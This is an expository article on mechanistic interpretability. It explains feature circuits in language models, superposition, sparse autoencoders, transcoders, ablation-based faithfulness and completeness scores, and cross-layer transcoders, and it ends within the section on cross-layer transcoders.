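# Do feature circuits stay interpretable when features are spread across many components?

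## Circuits, features and the ways a feature can be spread out

A feature circuit is a graph that explains one behaviour of a language model. Its nodes are features, which are properties of the text so far or of the next word that the model represents internally, such as "the subject is plural". Its arrows show which features cause which others, and the final arrows lead to the model's output. Feature circuits come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks.

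After the words "The athlete that the managers like", a competent model gives "does" a higher probability than "do", although the nearest noun is plural. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) traces this behaviour in Pythia-70M, a small open model, to a circuit simple enough for anyone who knows a little grammar to follow. Some features in the circuit detect the number of the main subject, others mark the boundary of the relative clause and help carry the number across it, and a third group promotes singular or plural verb forms.

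A feature circuit's graph is readable because a modest number of nodes produce the behavior and most of them have a plain label. Neither condition is guaranteed. Many neurons, several attention heads or a run of layers may jointly produce what looks like one feature, and the tools for finding features may split one feature into several. The graph then grows, changes from sentence to sentence, or fills up with nodes that nobody can name. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and how much of the explanation still holds when it does.

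### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-2 small, a much-studied early model, has 12), each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The model then turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next.

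Researchers call the running vector for a token the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own. Each block "reads" from the stream by taking a linear projection of it, and "writes" to the stream by adding a vector. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

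r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the attention block and m(i) the output of the MLP. Whatever a block adds therefore stays in the sum until some later block adds its negative. The linearity has another effect, which is that one could rotate all the axes of the stream, and rotate the matrices that use them to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A single coordinate of the stream has no special claim to mean anything.

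An attention block consists of heads that run in parallel, and each head adds its own vector to the stream. A head moves information between tokens by reading from one token's stream and adding to another's. An MLP acts on each token separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons' activations. Because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, a neuron is a more natural candidate for a unit of meaning than a coordinate of the stream. Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are the network's components, the parts its designers built.

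### Superposition and learned dictionaries

Neurons are not ideal nodes for a circuit because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, so features have to share them. Elhage and colleagues illustrated how limited the space for features is. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one, and everything they pass on has to go through the stream.

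Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Two features, A and B, are each either on or off, and they share a single number, to which A adds 1 and B adds −1. If only A is on, the number is 1; if only B is on, it is −1. A nonlinear decoder that reads the positive and negative parts separately recovers both features. It fails only when A and B are on together, because the number is then 0 and both appear to be off. If each feature is on independently in one of every hundred inputs, both are on in one of every ten thousand, and the decoder still accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear decoder never accounts for more than half of that variance, however rare the features are.

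According to the survey, a neuron that responds to more than one feature hints at superposition but doesn't prove it. For example, if two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. Yet the features don't overlap, and a rotation would separate them completely.

To undo the sharing, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, on a layer's activations. It learns a dictionary of directions, far more of them than the layer has dimensions, and rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few of them:

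x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε

Each v is a learned direction, each f measures how strongly that direction is active on the current input, b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Training rewards small error and few active terms. The dictionaries of Marks and colleagues had 64 directions for every activation dimension, and ε still accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance.

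Each entry in such a dictionary is called a latent. Many papers call it a feature, which assumes that it is a real feature of the model, though that is in doubt. Shi and colleagues set out six levels of claim about a feature. The weakest is that the activations carry some information about it. Stronger claims are that the method has found the model's own direction, or that intervening on the feature changes behaviour along the expected path. The strongest is that the account predicts the effects of interventions it was never fitted to. A tidy label on a latent supports only one of the weaker claims.

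An SAE describes what a layer holds and leaves open how the MLP computed it. A transcoder addresses the computation. It is a learned sparse substitute for an MLP, which takes the MLP's input h and predicts the MLP's output:

MLP(h) ≈ D · ReLU(U · h + b) + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The rows of U determine when each latent is active, and the columns of D are the vectors that the latents add to the stream. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) motivates the design with an example about surnames. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a latent for Polish surnames, located before an MLP, helps to activate some latent after it. Would a latent for English surnames have the same effect? Are there sentences where the Polish latent is active and the later one stays silent? A single experiment cannot answer. With transcoders, the direct effect of latent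 i on a later active latent j is a product,

zᵢ × (Dᵢ · uⱼ)

in which zᵢ is the activation of latent i on this input and the bracket is a fixed number that one can compute from the transcoders' weights, with uⱼ the row of U that belongs to latent j. The bracket holds for every input. It is, however, a fact about the substitute, and Shi and colleagues stress that it carries over to the model only as far as the approximation is good.

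Each latent in a per-layer transcoder writes to the output of only one layer, while a latent in a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers. The per-layer transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 latents each.

### Attribution, ablation and two scores

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour. The basic tool for finding which units matter is ablation, which means replacing a unit's activation with another value and observing how the output changes. Zero is an obvious but crude replacement, since later parts of the network may rely on the unit's average value as a constant. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation, which substitutes the unit's average over some reference data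 and so removes only the information that varies. Others substitute the value the unit takes on a different input. For example, one unit can be given the value it takes on "The teachers" while the model reads an otherwise unchanged input containing "The teacher". The change in the model's preference for "are" over "is" then measures that unit's effect.

Doing this separately for each of several hundred thousand latents is slow. Attribution replaces the experiment with a linear estimate:

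effect ≈ (gradient of the output measure with respect to the unit) × (new activation − old activation)

Two forward passes through the model and one backward pass give the estimate for all units at once. The estimate is a linear approximation, so it can be inaccurate. Marks and colleagues found that it underestimated effects in the earliest layers, and they used a more compute-intensive version that takes the gradient at ten points between the two activations.

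Selecting the units with the largest effects gives a candidate circuit C, which then has to pass a test of its own. Let m be the behaviour under study, usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Write m(M) for its average value in the full model, m(C) for its value when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, m(M∖C) for its value when they ablate the circuit and keep the rest, and m(∅) for its value when they ablate everything. Then

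faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that the circuit reproduces alone, and its ideal value is 1. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour remains when the circuit is removed, so its ideal value is 0. Both values depend on the choice of ablation.

A toy example from Wang and colleagues shows why one score is not enough. A model contains two identical circuits in parallel and gives the right answer if either of them works. A researcher who finds only one will measure a faithfulness of 1 and may think the work is finished. But ablating that circuit changes nothing, because the other circuit still produces the right answer, so completeness is also 1, which is the worst possible value.

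Their real case had a milder form of the same problem. They studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification, and found a circuit of 26 attention heads that kept 87% of the model's logit difference. To test completeness more strictly than the formula above does, they removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a greedy search for sets that would make the two differ found some with a gap of up to 3.09 logits, against an original logit difference of 3.56. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes in a way that made no evident sense. So a carefully checked, hand-built circuit for a narrow task in a small model was largely faithful but still incomplete.

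### Five things called "distributed"

Writers in this field use "distributed" to describe at least five situations, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Researchers who call a feature spread out most commonly mean that it spreads over many neurons in one layer. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two forms of this. In representational superposition, the model has already computed the feature and only stores it compactly, as it does in the residual stream. In computational superposition, the neurons that do the computing each take part in many features at once. Shi and colleagues recount two of that paper's results on the Pythia models. Neurons that detect a certain compound word each respond to unrelated phrases too, but the sum of three of them identifies the compound almost perfectly. Ablating a neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8%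 in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The smaller effect could come from wider spreading in the larger model or from other units compensating for the ablated neuron.

A feature may also be the joint work of several layers, which researchers call cross-layer superposition. This is easy to confuse with a feature that one layer writes and later layers leave in place. Suppose that in a 12-layer model layer 3 adds the direction for "the subject is plural" at strength 1, and no later block touches it. The stream is a running sum, so the direction is still there at layer 12, and SAEs trained separately on each layer will learn ten latents for a single computation. Now suppose instead that layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 each add the same direction at strength 0.25. From layer 6 onwards the stream is the same as in the first case. But ablating layer 3's contribution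 removes the feature altogether in the first case and leaves three quarters of it in the second, provided the other layers do not depend on layer 3's share. The graph should differ too. Ten copies of a persisting feature can be merged into one node without losing information about the computation, because the edges between them don't represent anything the model does. Merging the four contributions requires a decision about what counts as a step, because each came from a separate block's computation.

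In a real model, it is hard to tell whether several layers form a feature together or an early layer forms it and later ones amplify it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, points out that single-layer SAEs miss how a feature evolves across layers, so they are little help here. Researchers who trained one dictionary on several layers at once found latents that stayed strong across most layers while their directions drifted. According to Shi and colleagues, the original report of this result allowed both readings.

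Attention heads can share a feature in the same way as neurons. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) calls this attention superposition and cites a constructed case in which two heads jointly carry five separate attention operations. Researchers usually interpret a head by looking at its attention pattern, which shows the tokens it draws information from. If the head does parts of several jobs, its pattern is a blend and may mislead about each of them. In other cases, several heads each do the whole job. Wang and colleagues found three "Name Mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, and each copied names more than 95% of the time when tested alone. Because these heads are duplicates, a reader of the circuit loses little by treating them as one.

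Spreading over latents differs from the other kinds because the dictionary can cause it. Shi and colleagues report a comparison in which an ordinary SAE assigned 593 latents to a cluster around a single high-variance direction. A second SAE for the same model, trained to preserve the model's output as well as later activations, assigned two. Ablating the direction at every token after the first barely changed the model's output, so most of the 593 latents described variation that didn't affect behaviour. In a related fault, absorption, a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a general latent should cover. Anyone who concludes from the number of latents in a circuit that the model's computation is diffuse first has to rule out the dictionary as the cause.

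In the last sense, a feature is spread across backup units, which seem to act only when others stop working. When Wang and colleagues ablated all their Name Mover heads at once, they expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads compensated. They guessed that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might encourage it to develop backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer increased its contribution to the answer. The size of the repair is the ablated part's direct contribution minus the drop that ablating it causes. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head contributes 0.5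 logits directly to the right answer, but ablating it lowers that answer's logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the network has compensated for about 0.3.

Recent work suggests that "backup" is a misleading name for many of these units. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of the ablated signal gradually instead of deleting it. They used a true-or-false task in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, where one or two neurons carry about half of the verdict. Let λ be the strength of the signal in those core neurons, with 1 for the normal value, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for the value belonging to the opposite answer. The contribution of a later unit then follows a straight line,

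E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core signal and γ is a fixed slope. For 52 of the 81 later units that the core could reach, γ was reliably negative. Such a unit pushes against the core's answer all the time, in proportion to the core's signal. Weaken the signal and the opposition weakens with it, which an experimenter who only compares "on" with "off" will record as help arriving. Of the ten heads in the indirect-object circuit that the method could reach, seven followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

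The authors chose units with easily interpreted effects on words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of 52 in 81 is weak evidence about networks in general. The linear relationship also holds only within the signal's normal range. But if the result generalises, much of what looks like a hidden backup is already active in the intact model and belongs in the circuit from the start, with a minus sign.

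### Two units or a hundred

Simple arithmetic can help estimate how much spreading a feature across units damages a circuit. Suppose a feature adds 1 logit to the right answer, several units carry equal parts of that effect, and their contributions simply add up. A researcher keeps the ten largest units and ablates the rest.

| Units sharing the effect | Effect of each, in logits | Share kept by the ten largest | Edges between two such groups |
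|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% | 4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100% | 100 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 50% | 400 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10% | 10,000 |

With 2 units, the circuit keeps the whole effect, so its faithfulness is 1 and its completeness is 0. With 100 units, it keeps a tenth of the effect, so its faithfulness is 0.1 and its completeness is 0.9. The method ranked the units correctly, and the model's output is the same in both cases.

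Spreading features out affects edges more than nodes, because the number of edges grows with the square of the number of units. If one feature causes another, each has 2 units, and every unit of the first connects to every unit of the second, the graph needs 4 edges. With 100 units each, it needs 10,000, and if the full logit flows through them, each carries on average a ten-thousandth of it. Cut-offs widen the gap between the two cases. In the circuit they annotated by hand, Marks and colleagues kept only nodes with an effect of at least 0.1. That rule would keep both units of 0.5 but discard all 100 units of the more spread-out feature, so the circuit would omit a feature that the model still uses.

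Equal shares are close to a worst case. Real effects tend to be uneven, and if a few units had large effects and many had small ones, the ten-unit circuit would fall somewhere between the rows of the table. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes. In the example with 2 units, faithfulness jumps to 1 almost at once as the circuit grows. With 100 equal units, it rises in a straight line, so no size is a natural place to stop.

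The circuit's interpretability also depends heavily on whether the hundred units do the same thing. If all of them are active on plural subjects and push towards plural verbs, a researcher can draw them as a single node with an effect of 1, and the 10,000 arrows between two such groups become one. If they do slightly different things, or are active on different sentences, a single node hides those differences.

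### When a correct circuit explains nothing

Faithfulness and completeness alone cannot show whether a circuit is interpretable. If the circuit is the entire model, it gets perfect scores on both but explains nothing. Its faithfulness is exactly 1 because it is the model, and its completeness is exactly 0 because ablating it leaves nothing.

A circuit can therefore be causally correct and still fail as an explanation. It may have too many nodes and edges to understand. It may also vary too much across inputs. Arora and colleagues allow both the nodes and the edges of a circuit to depend on the input, and if every sentence produces a new graph, no single graph describes the behaviour. Or the nodes may be hard to label, in which case nobody can say what the circuit computes, even if it is small and stable. The question is whether the behaviours that matter have circuits that are both causally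 correct and interpretable. Such a circuit reproduces most of the effect, and ablating it leaves little of the effect. It is also small enough to read, stable across the inputs that show the behaviour, and built from nodes whose labels predict what they do.

These demands conflict. Marks and colleagues raised their cut-off to 0.1 to keep the number of nodes they had to annotate manageable. The resulting circuit, the one from the athlete and managers example, has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

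## The case that sparse features keep circuits small

If a feature is a direction that runs across a hundred neurons, a circuit made of neurons needs a hundred nodes to include it, while a circuit made of dictionary latents may need only one. On this view, the model computes in a fairly small number of steps, but superposition spreads each step over many neurons and heads. Many circuits then look diffuse because researchers have drawn them in the wrong units, and a good dictionary would undo the spreading.

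Two papers from 2024 gave the view its present form. Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents and found them far smaller than circuits built from neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda, addressed the MLP, where SAEs describe the inputs and outputs but not the computation between them. Both papers used small models, the largest with about 2 billion parameters, and later work has contested some of their main claims, including the advantage over neurons.

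### From sentence pairs to a graph

Marks and colleagues' algorithm takes pairs of inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a measure of the model's output, such as how much more probability the model assigns to "are" than to "is". These two inputs differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so any change in the measure comes from that difference.

Next, the researchers replace the activation vector at each attention output, each MLP output and each layer's residual stream with the SAE's version of it, a sum of latents plus the error ε. This total equals the original vector exactly, so the model's output does not change. But each latent's activation is now a separate variable, so the researchers can compute its gradient or change its value. The error is also a variable and gets its own node. Dropping it would change what every later layer receives, and a circuit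 found in the altered model might not exist in the original.

The algorithm then estimates the effect of every latent and every error at every token position, using integrated gradients, the ten-point version of attribution. It averages the estimates over all the pairs and keeps the nodes whose average effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold. In templated sentences, where the third word, for example, always plays the same role, a latent that matters at two positions counts as two nodes. In ordinary text, the algorithm adds up a latent's effects over all positions, so each latent counts as one node.

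Edges need more care, because one latent can affect another both directly and through latents in between. Suppose u is a latent in layer 2 and d a latent in layer 4. The edge from u to d should count only the direct route, so the algorithm holds everything between them fixed and computes

edge effect ≈ (effect of d on the output, per unit) × (direct effect of u on d, per unit) × (change in u)

If u rises by 2 between the two sentences, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 0.3 to the output measure, the edge from u to d has an effect of 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. A second threshold removes weak edges. For the relative-clause circuit in Pythia-70M, this threshold was 0.01, a tenth of the threshold for nodes.

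Averaging over pairs can hide latents that have a large effect on only a few sentences. If a latent has an effect of 2 on one sentence in fifty and none on the others, its average effect is 0.04, and the graph omits it. The graph therefore describes the dataset as a whole and may not fit any single sentence well. This matters because later studies found that many latents do not recur from one example of a task to the next.

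### Agreement circuits in latents and in neurons

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence. In the simplest, the verb directly follows its subject ("The parents" and then "is" or "are"). In the others, the subject and verb are both inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers" and then "like"), or a relative clause or prepositional phrase separates them ("The secretaries near the cars" and then "have"). They used Pythia-70M with their own SAEs, and the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B with published SAEs that have 16,384 latents per sublayer. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm on neurons.

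In Pythia, about 100 nodes in the latent circuits accounted for more than half of the behaviour, while the same share took roughly 1,500 neurons. In Gemma, the figures were 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. Ablating a few nodes from the latent circuits abolished the behaviour, while the same result took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. The gap between latents and neurons was wider in Gemma, the larger model, which is encouraging for scaling the method, but the comparison covers only two models.

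Those scores leave out the first third of the network, because early layers respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different words from the sentences used to find the circuit. The scores are also averages over the four kinds of sentence. The 86-node Pythia circuit for sentences with a relative clause had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so either that kind is much harder than the average or faithfulness rises very steeply at around a hundred nodes.

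Error nodes are a bigger difficulty. Each counts as one node, but it is a vector with as many dimensions as the activation it belongs to, and nobody can label it. A circuit of 100 nodes that includes error nodes is therefore less compact than it appears. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that this made the comparison with neurons unfair and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing those of the attention and MLP sublayers did limited damage, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited faithfulness however many latents were added. This is unsurprising, since everything a layer passes on travels through the residual stream, but it means that part of the agreement behaviour depended on activity the dictionaries had missed. An earlier version of the paper noted that error nodes had a smaller share of the total effect in circuits from better SAEs. If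 that holds generally, the problem lies in the quality of the dictionaries and could shrink as they improve.

The claim that neurons make agreement circuits large is much weaker than it was in 2024. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, whether or not a nonlinearity acts on it. Many of their 1,500 or 50,000 neurons could therefore be coordinates of the residual stream, which nobody expects to mean anything individually. Arora and colleagues reran the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B with several choices of unit and found that MLP neurons can match SAE latents for sparsity. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an agreement circuit in Pythia-1B made of attention heads and about one in 6,000 of the MLP neurons examined. This circuit was nearly as necessary and sufficient for the behaviour as the full set, although the paper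 does not present it as the complete mechanism. *RelP* (2025) repeated the Pythia-70M test with a different attribution method, relevance patching, and obtained more faithful neuron circuits than integrated gradients had. Relevance patching also improved latent circuits that excluded attention and MLP error nodes.

The claim that latents are easier to label than neurons rests on separate evidence. Marks and colleagues asked human raters to score the interpretability of units from Pythia on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6, and the neurons most involved in agreement averaged 30.2. Random latents averaged 52.8, and the latents most involved in agreement averaged 62.3. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so they were not a typical group. They also tended to label latents by topic and overlook grammar, which is a drawback in a study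 of agreement.

Reading the circuits produced an account of how the models work. Gemma's circuit has 223 nodes and also has a faithfulness of 0.21. It works much like Pythia's, detecting the subject's number and carrying it across the intervening phrase. Unlike Pythia's, it contains latents that stay active throughout a plural noun phrase but switch off on a singular phrase inside it. In each model, the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases shared over 85% of their latents, which suggests that the model treats the two constructions as nearly the same problem. They overlapped less with the circuits for the two simpler kinds of sentence.

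Linguists had already described agreement, but the researchers also looked for behaviours that nobody had chosen in advance. They took words from a large text corpus that Pythia-70M predicted confidently and correctly, grouped them by similarities in the model's internal state, and computed a circuit for each of the thousands of groups. One group consisted of places where the next word is "to" before a verb. Its circuit showed two mechanisms, although the group looked like a single behaviour. One mechanism recognises words that can come directly before "to", as in "They were excited to", and the other recognises an object between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". The researchers left the evaluation of these circuits as an open problem, so the examples show that the method can suggest explanations but give little evidence of how often those explanations are right.

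### SHIFT: editing a classifier through its circuit

If a circuit's labels are correct, a person should be able to use them to change the model predictably. Marks and colleagues tested this with SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). A person finds the circuit behind a classifier's decisions, reads the label of every latent in it, and deletes the latents that should be irrelevant to the task.

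Their test used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could score perfectly by learning gender alone. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, where chance accuracy is 50% for both profession and gender.

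The circuit had 67 latents in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. The researchers judged 55 and 43 of them irrelevant, including one that activates on female-related words and promotes words such as "husband". They set the irrelevant latents to zero and, in a final optional step, retrained the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still at zero.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
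|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Neurons deleted instead | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

The "worst group" is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession that the classifier does worst on. The original classifiers mostly detected gender. After SHIFT and retraining, they were about as good as classifiers trained on balanced data, even though the procedure never used balanced data. Deleting the same number of random latents changed almost nothing.

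No one could carry out SHIFT with neurons, because hardly any neurons in the circuit had a recognisable meaning. The neuron row in the table instead shows an automatic selection that used the balanced data to find the neurons most responsible for the gender bias. Even with the balanced data, this selection did badly because those neurons were also useful for recognising professions. Gender and profession mostly did not share latents, which makes this comparison the clearest evidence in the paper that the choice of unit matters.

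*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the experiment's task is too simple to validate the method, because gender shows up in individual words such as "she". The post describes a cruder alternative, which deletes gender-related words from the biased training data and trains a classifier on a different model's word embeddings, before any layer has processed them. This classifier reached 92.7% on the balanced data, against 89% for one trained on balanced data, though the first figure comes from one favourable random seed and the approach worked less well with Pythia's embeddings. The circuit lends the objection some support, since Marks and colleagues observed that many of its nodes simply detect gendered pronouns or names.

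SHIFT can reveal a bias that nobody has noticed, whereas a person has to know about a bias before deleting the words that carry it. But the researchers had built this bias into the data themselves, so the experiment did not test that advantage. SHIFT shows that people can read some latents well enough to edit a model with them. It provides little evidence about features that a model has to compute over several layers, which are the most at risk of being spread out.

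### Why an MLP breaks the chain between latents

A circuit of SAE latents has a gap wherever it passes through an MLP. SAEs can supply readable latents before the MLP and readable latents after it, but the path between them runs through the neurons. Each latent is usually a mixture of very many neurons, and each neuron has its own nonlinearity. The effect of latent A, before the MLP, on latent B, after it, is a sum over all the neurons n:

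effect of A on B, per unit = sum over n of (A → n) × sₙ × (n → B)

The first and last factors are fixed weights. The middle factor, sₙ, is the slope of the neuron's nonlinearity and depends on the input. For a ReLU neuron, sₙ is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off.

Suppose A affects B through two neurons, and the fixed weights multiply to 1 along the path through the first and to −1 along the path through the second. A then raises B on sentences where only the first neuron is on, lowers B by the same amount where only the second is on, and has no effect where both are on. An experiment on one sentence shows only one of these effects. Averaging over sentences may well give zero, which wrongly suggests that A and B are unconnected. The complete rule has to list every neuron, and an MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them.

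Dunefsky and colleagues avoid the neurons by replacing the MLP with a transcoder, whose hidden units (latents) are sparse and mostly readable. Because the residual stream adds up whatever earlier parts write to it, latent i contributes zᵢ × (Dᵢ · uⱼ) to a later active latent j, where zᵢ is latent i's activation and Dᵢ · uⱼ is a fixed weight. If the weight is 0.8 and latent i has an activation of 5 on a sentence, it contributes 4. On a sentence where latent i is inactive, it contributes nothing, but the weight of 0.8 can still be inspected.

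This settles the question about surnames that experiments on single sentences leave open. A researcher can list every earlier latent with a large weight into latent j and see whether the Polish and English ones both appear. Large negative weights show what might keep latent j inactive even when a Polish surname is present. In the same way, multiplying latent j's input vector, uⱼ, by each word's embedding shows which words activate the latent most directly.

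To build a circuit, the researchers start with one latent on one input, rank its contributors, keep the largest, and repeat the process for each of those. They then merge the resulting paths into a graph. When a path runs through an attention head, they take the head's attention pattern as given, so the graph can show what information the head moved but not why it attended to that word. They also treat layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block, as multiplication by a constant.

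Switching to transcoders does not seem to make features harder to interpret. In one comparison, a rater examined a shuffled mix of 50 random latents from a transcoder in Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE on the same MLP's input, without knowing which were which. The rater found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's. In the three models tested, transcoders also preserved the model's accuracy at least as well as SAEs at the same sparsity, although the researchers tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

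### Nine latents explained blind

A researcher who has seen the sentences that activate a latent will tend to find a circuit that fits them. To avoid this, Dunefsky and colleagues picked nine latents from the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and tried to work out from the circuits what each responded to, without reading any of the text that activated it. They could use the transcoders' weights and compute circuits for sentences whose words were hidden. In seven of the nine studies, they also hid which first-layer latents were active, because those mostly correspond to single words and would nearly reveal the sentence.

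In one of the two studies without that rule, the circuit led back to a semicolon at the current position, a year just before it, a surname before that, and an opening bracket a few words earlier. The researchers guessed that the latent activates on semicolons in academic citations, and the sentences confirmed their guess.

By their own scoring, five guesses were right, two were mostly right and two were wrong. One of the five right guesses was that a latent would be largely uninterpretable. In one of the wrong guesses, they expected a latent to respond to biology as a subject of study, but it also responded to chemistry, psychology and economics. Nine latents from one layer of one model are a small sample, but the test was hard, and the results suggest that the fixed weights contain information about when a latent is active.

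The case studies also showed differences between the transcoders and the model. One latent responded to "caught" as a participle. In the original model, its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When the researchers replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the values were 16.45 and 9.00, so most of the distinction had disappeared. The same replacement reduced the citation latent's activation from about 12 to about 5 on two test phrases. A circuit traced through the transcoders would give a poor account of how the model distinguishes the two uses of "caught", even if its nodes were easy to interpret.

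### Counting years

The paper directly compares transcoder latents with neurons on a task that others had already analysed in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 37. Earlier work had traced much of this ability to neurons in the MLP of layer 10. Dunefsky and colleagues wrote 100 such prompts, one for each two-digit ending from 00 to 99, and measured the total probability of the later years minus that of the earlier or equal ones. They ranked the layer-10 transcoder's latents and, separately, the MLP's neurons by how much their activations varied across the prompts, then ablated all but the top few in each ranking.

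A handful of latents recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to match them. The top latents were also easy to understand. Each is active on starting years in a certain range and raises the probability of the years that follow. But the 24th latent raised the probability of all years about equally, and adding it made performance drop sharply. Performance recovered when that latent was removed by hand. Even the full transcoder fell short of the original MLP, so although a few latents account for most of the computation, the full set still leaves some of it unexplained.

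The comparison covers a single MLP, and a per-layer transcoder can only compress within a single MLP. It can represent a feature spread over thousands of neurons in one layer with a single latent. But if four layers each contribute a quarter of the same feature, four separate transcoders will represent it with at least four latents, each with its own edges.

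## The case for merging features that several layers share

Researchers can use a single latent to represent a feature that several layers share, rather than one latent per layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) for an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. Theirs is the main method so far for handling features spread over layers, and other groups have since rebuilt it for open models.

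### One latent that writes to many layers

The method relies on a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

z(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · z(1) + D(2→ℓ) · z(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · z(ℓ)

x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ, and z(ℓ) lists the activations of the latents that take it as input. The rows of E(ℓ) determine when those latents are active. D(k→ℓ) holds the vectors that latents from layer k add at layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) is the resulting prediction of the MLP's real output, y(ℓ). JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

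Training minimises the sum of a prediction error and a sparsity penalty:

loss = Σ over layers |ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)|² + λ × Σ over latents tanh(c × |Dᵢ| × zᵢ)

Dᵢ is one long vector made by joining the vectors that latent i writes to the different layers. The researchers choose the constants λ and c. The tanh function rises almost in proportion to its input at first, then levels off at 1.

This penalty favors merging. In the earlier example, layers 3 to 6 each add the plural-subject direction at strength 0.25. If the tanh has levelled off, the total penalty is about 4λ for four separate latents and about λ for one cross-layer latent. If activations are weak enough that tanh is still close to proportional, the penalty in units of λc is 4 × 0.25 = 1 for the four latents and √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5 for the merged one. However, the merged latent reads only the stream at layer 3, so it can predict what layer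 6 adds only to the extent that the stream at layer 3 determines it.

In trained CLTs, some latents write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall in between. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and an error of about 11.5%. A CLT for Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active, and an error of 21.7%.

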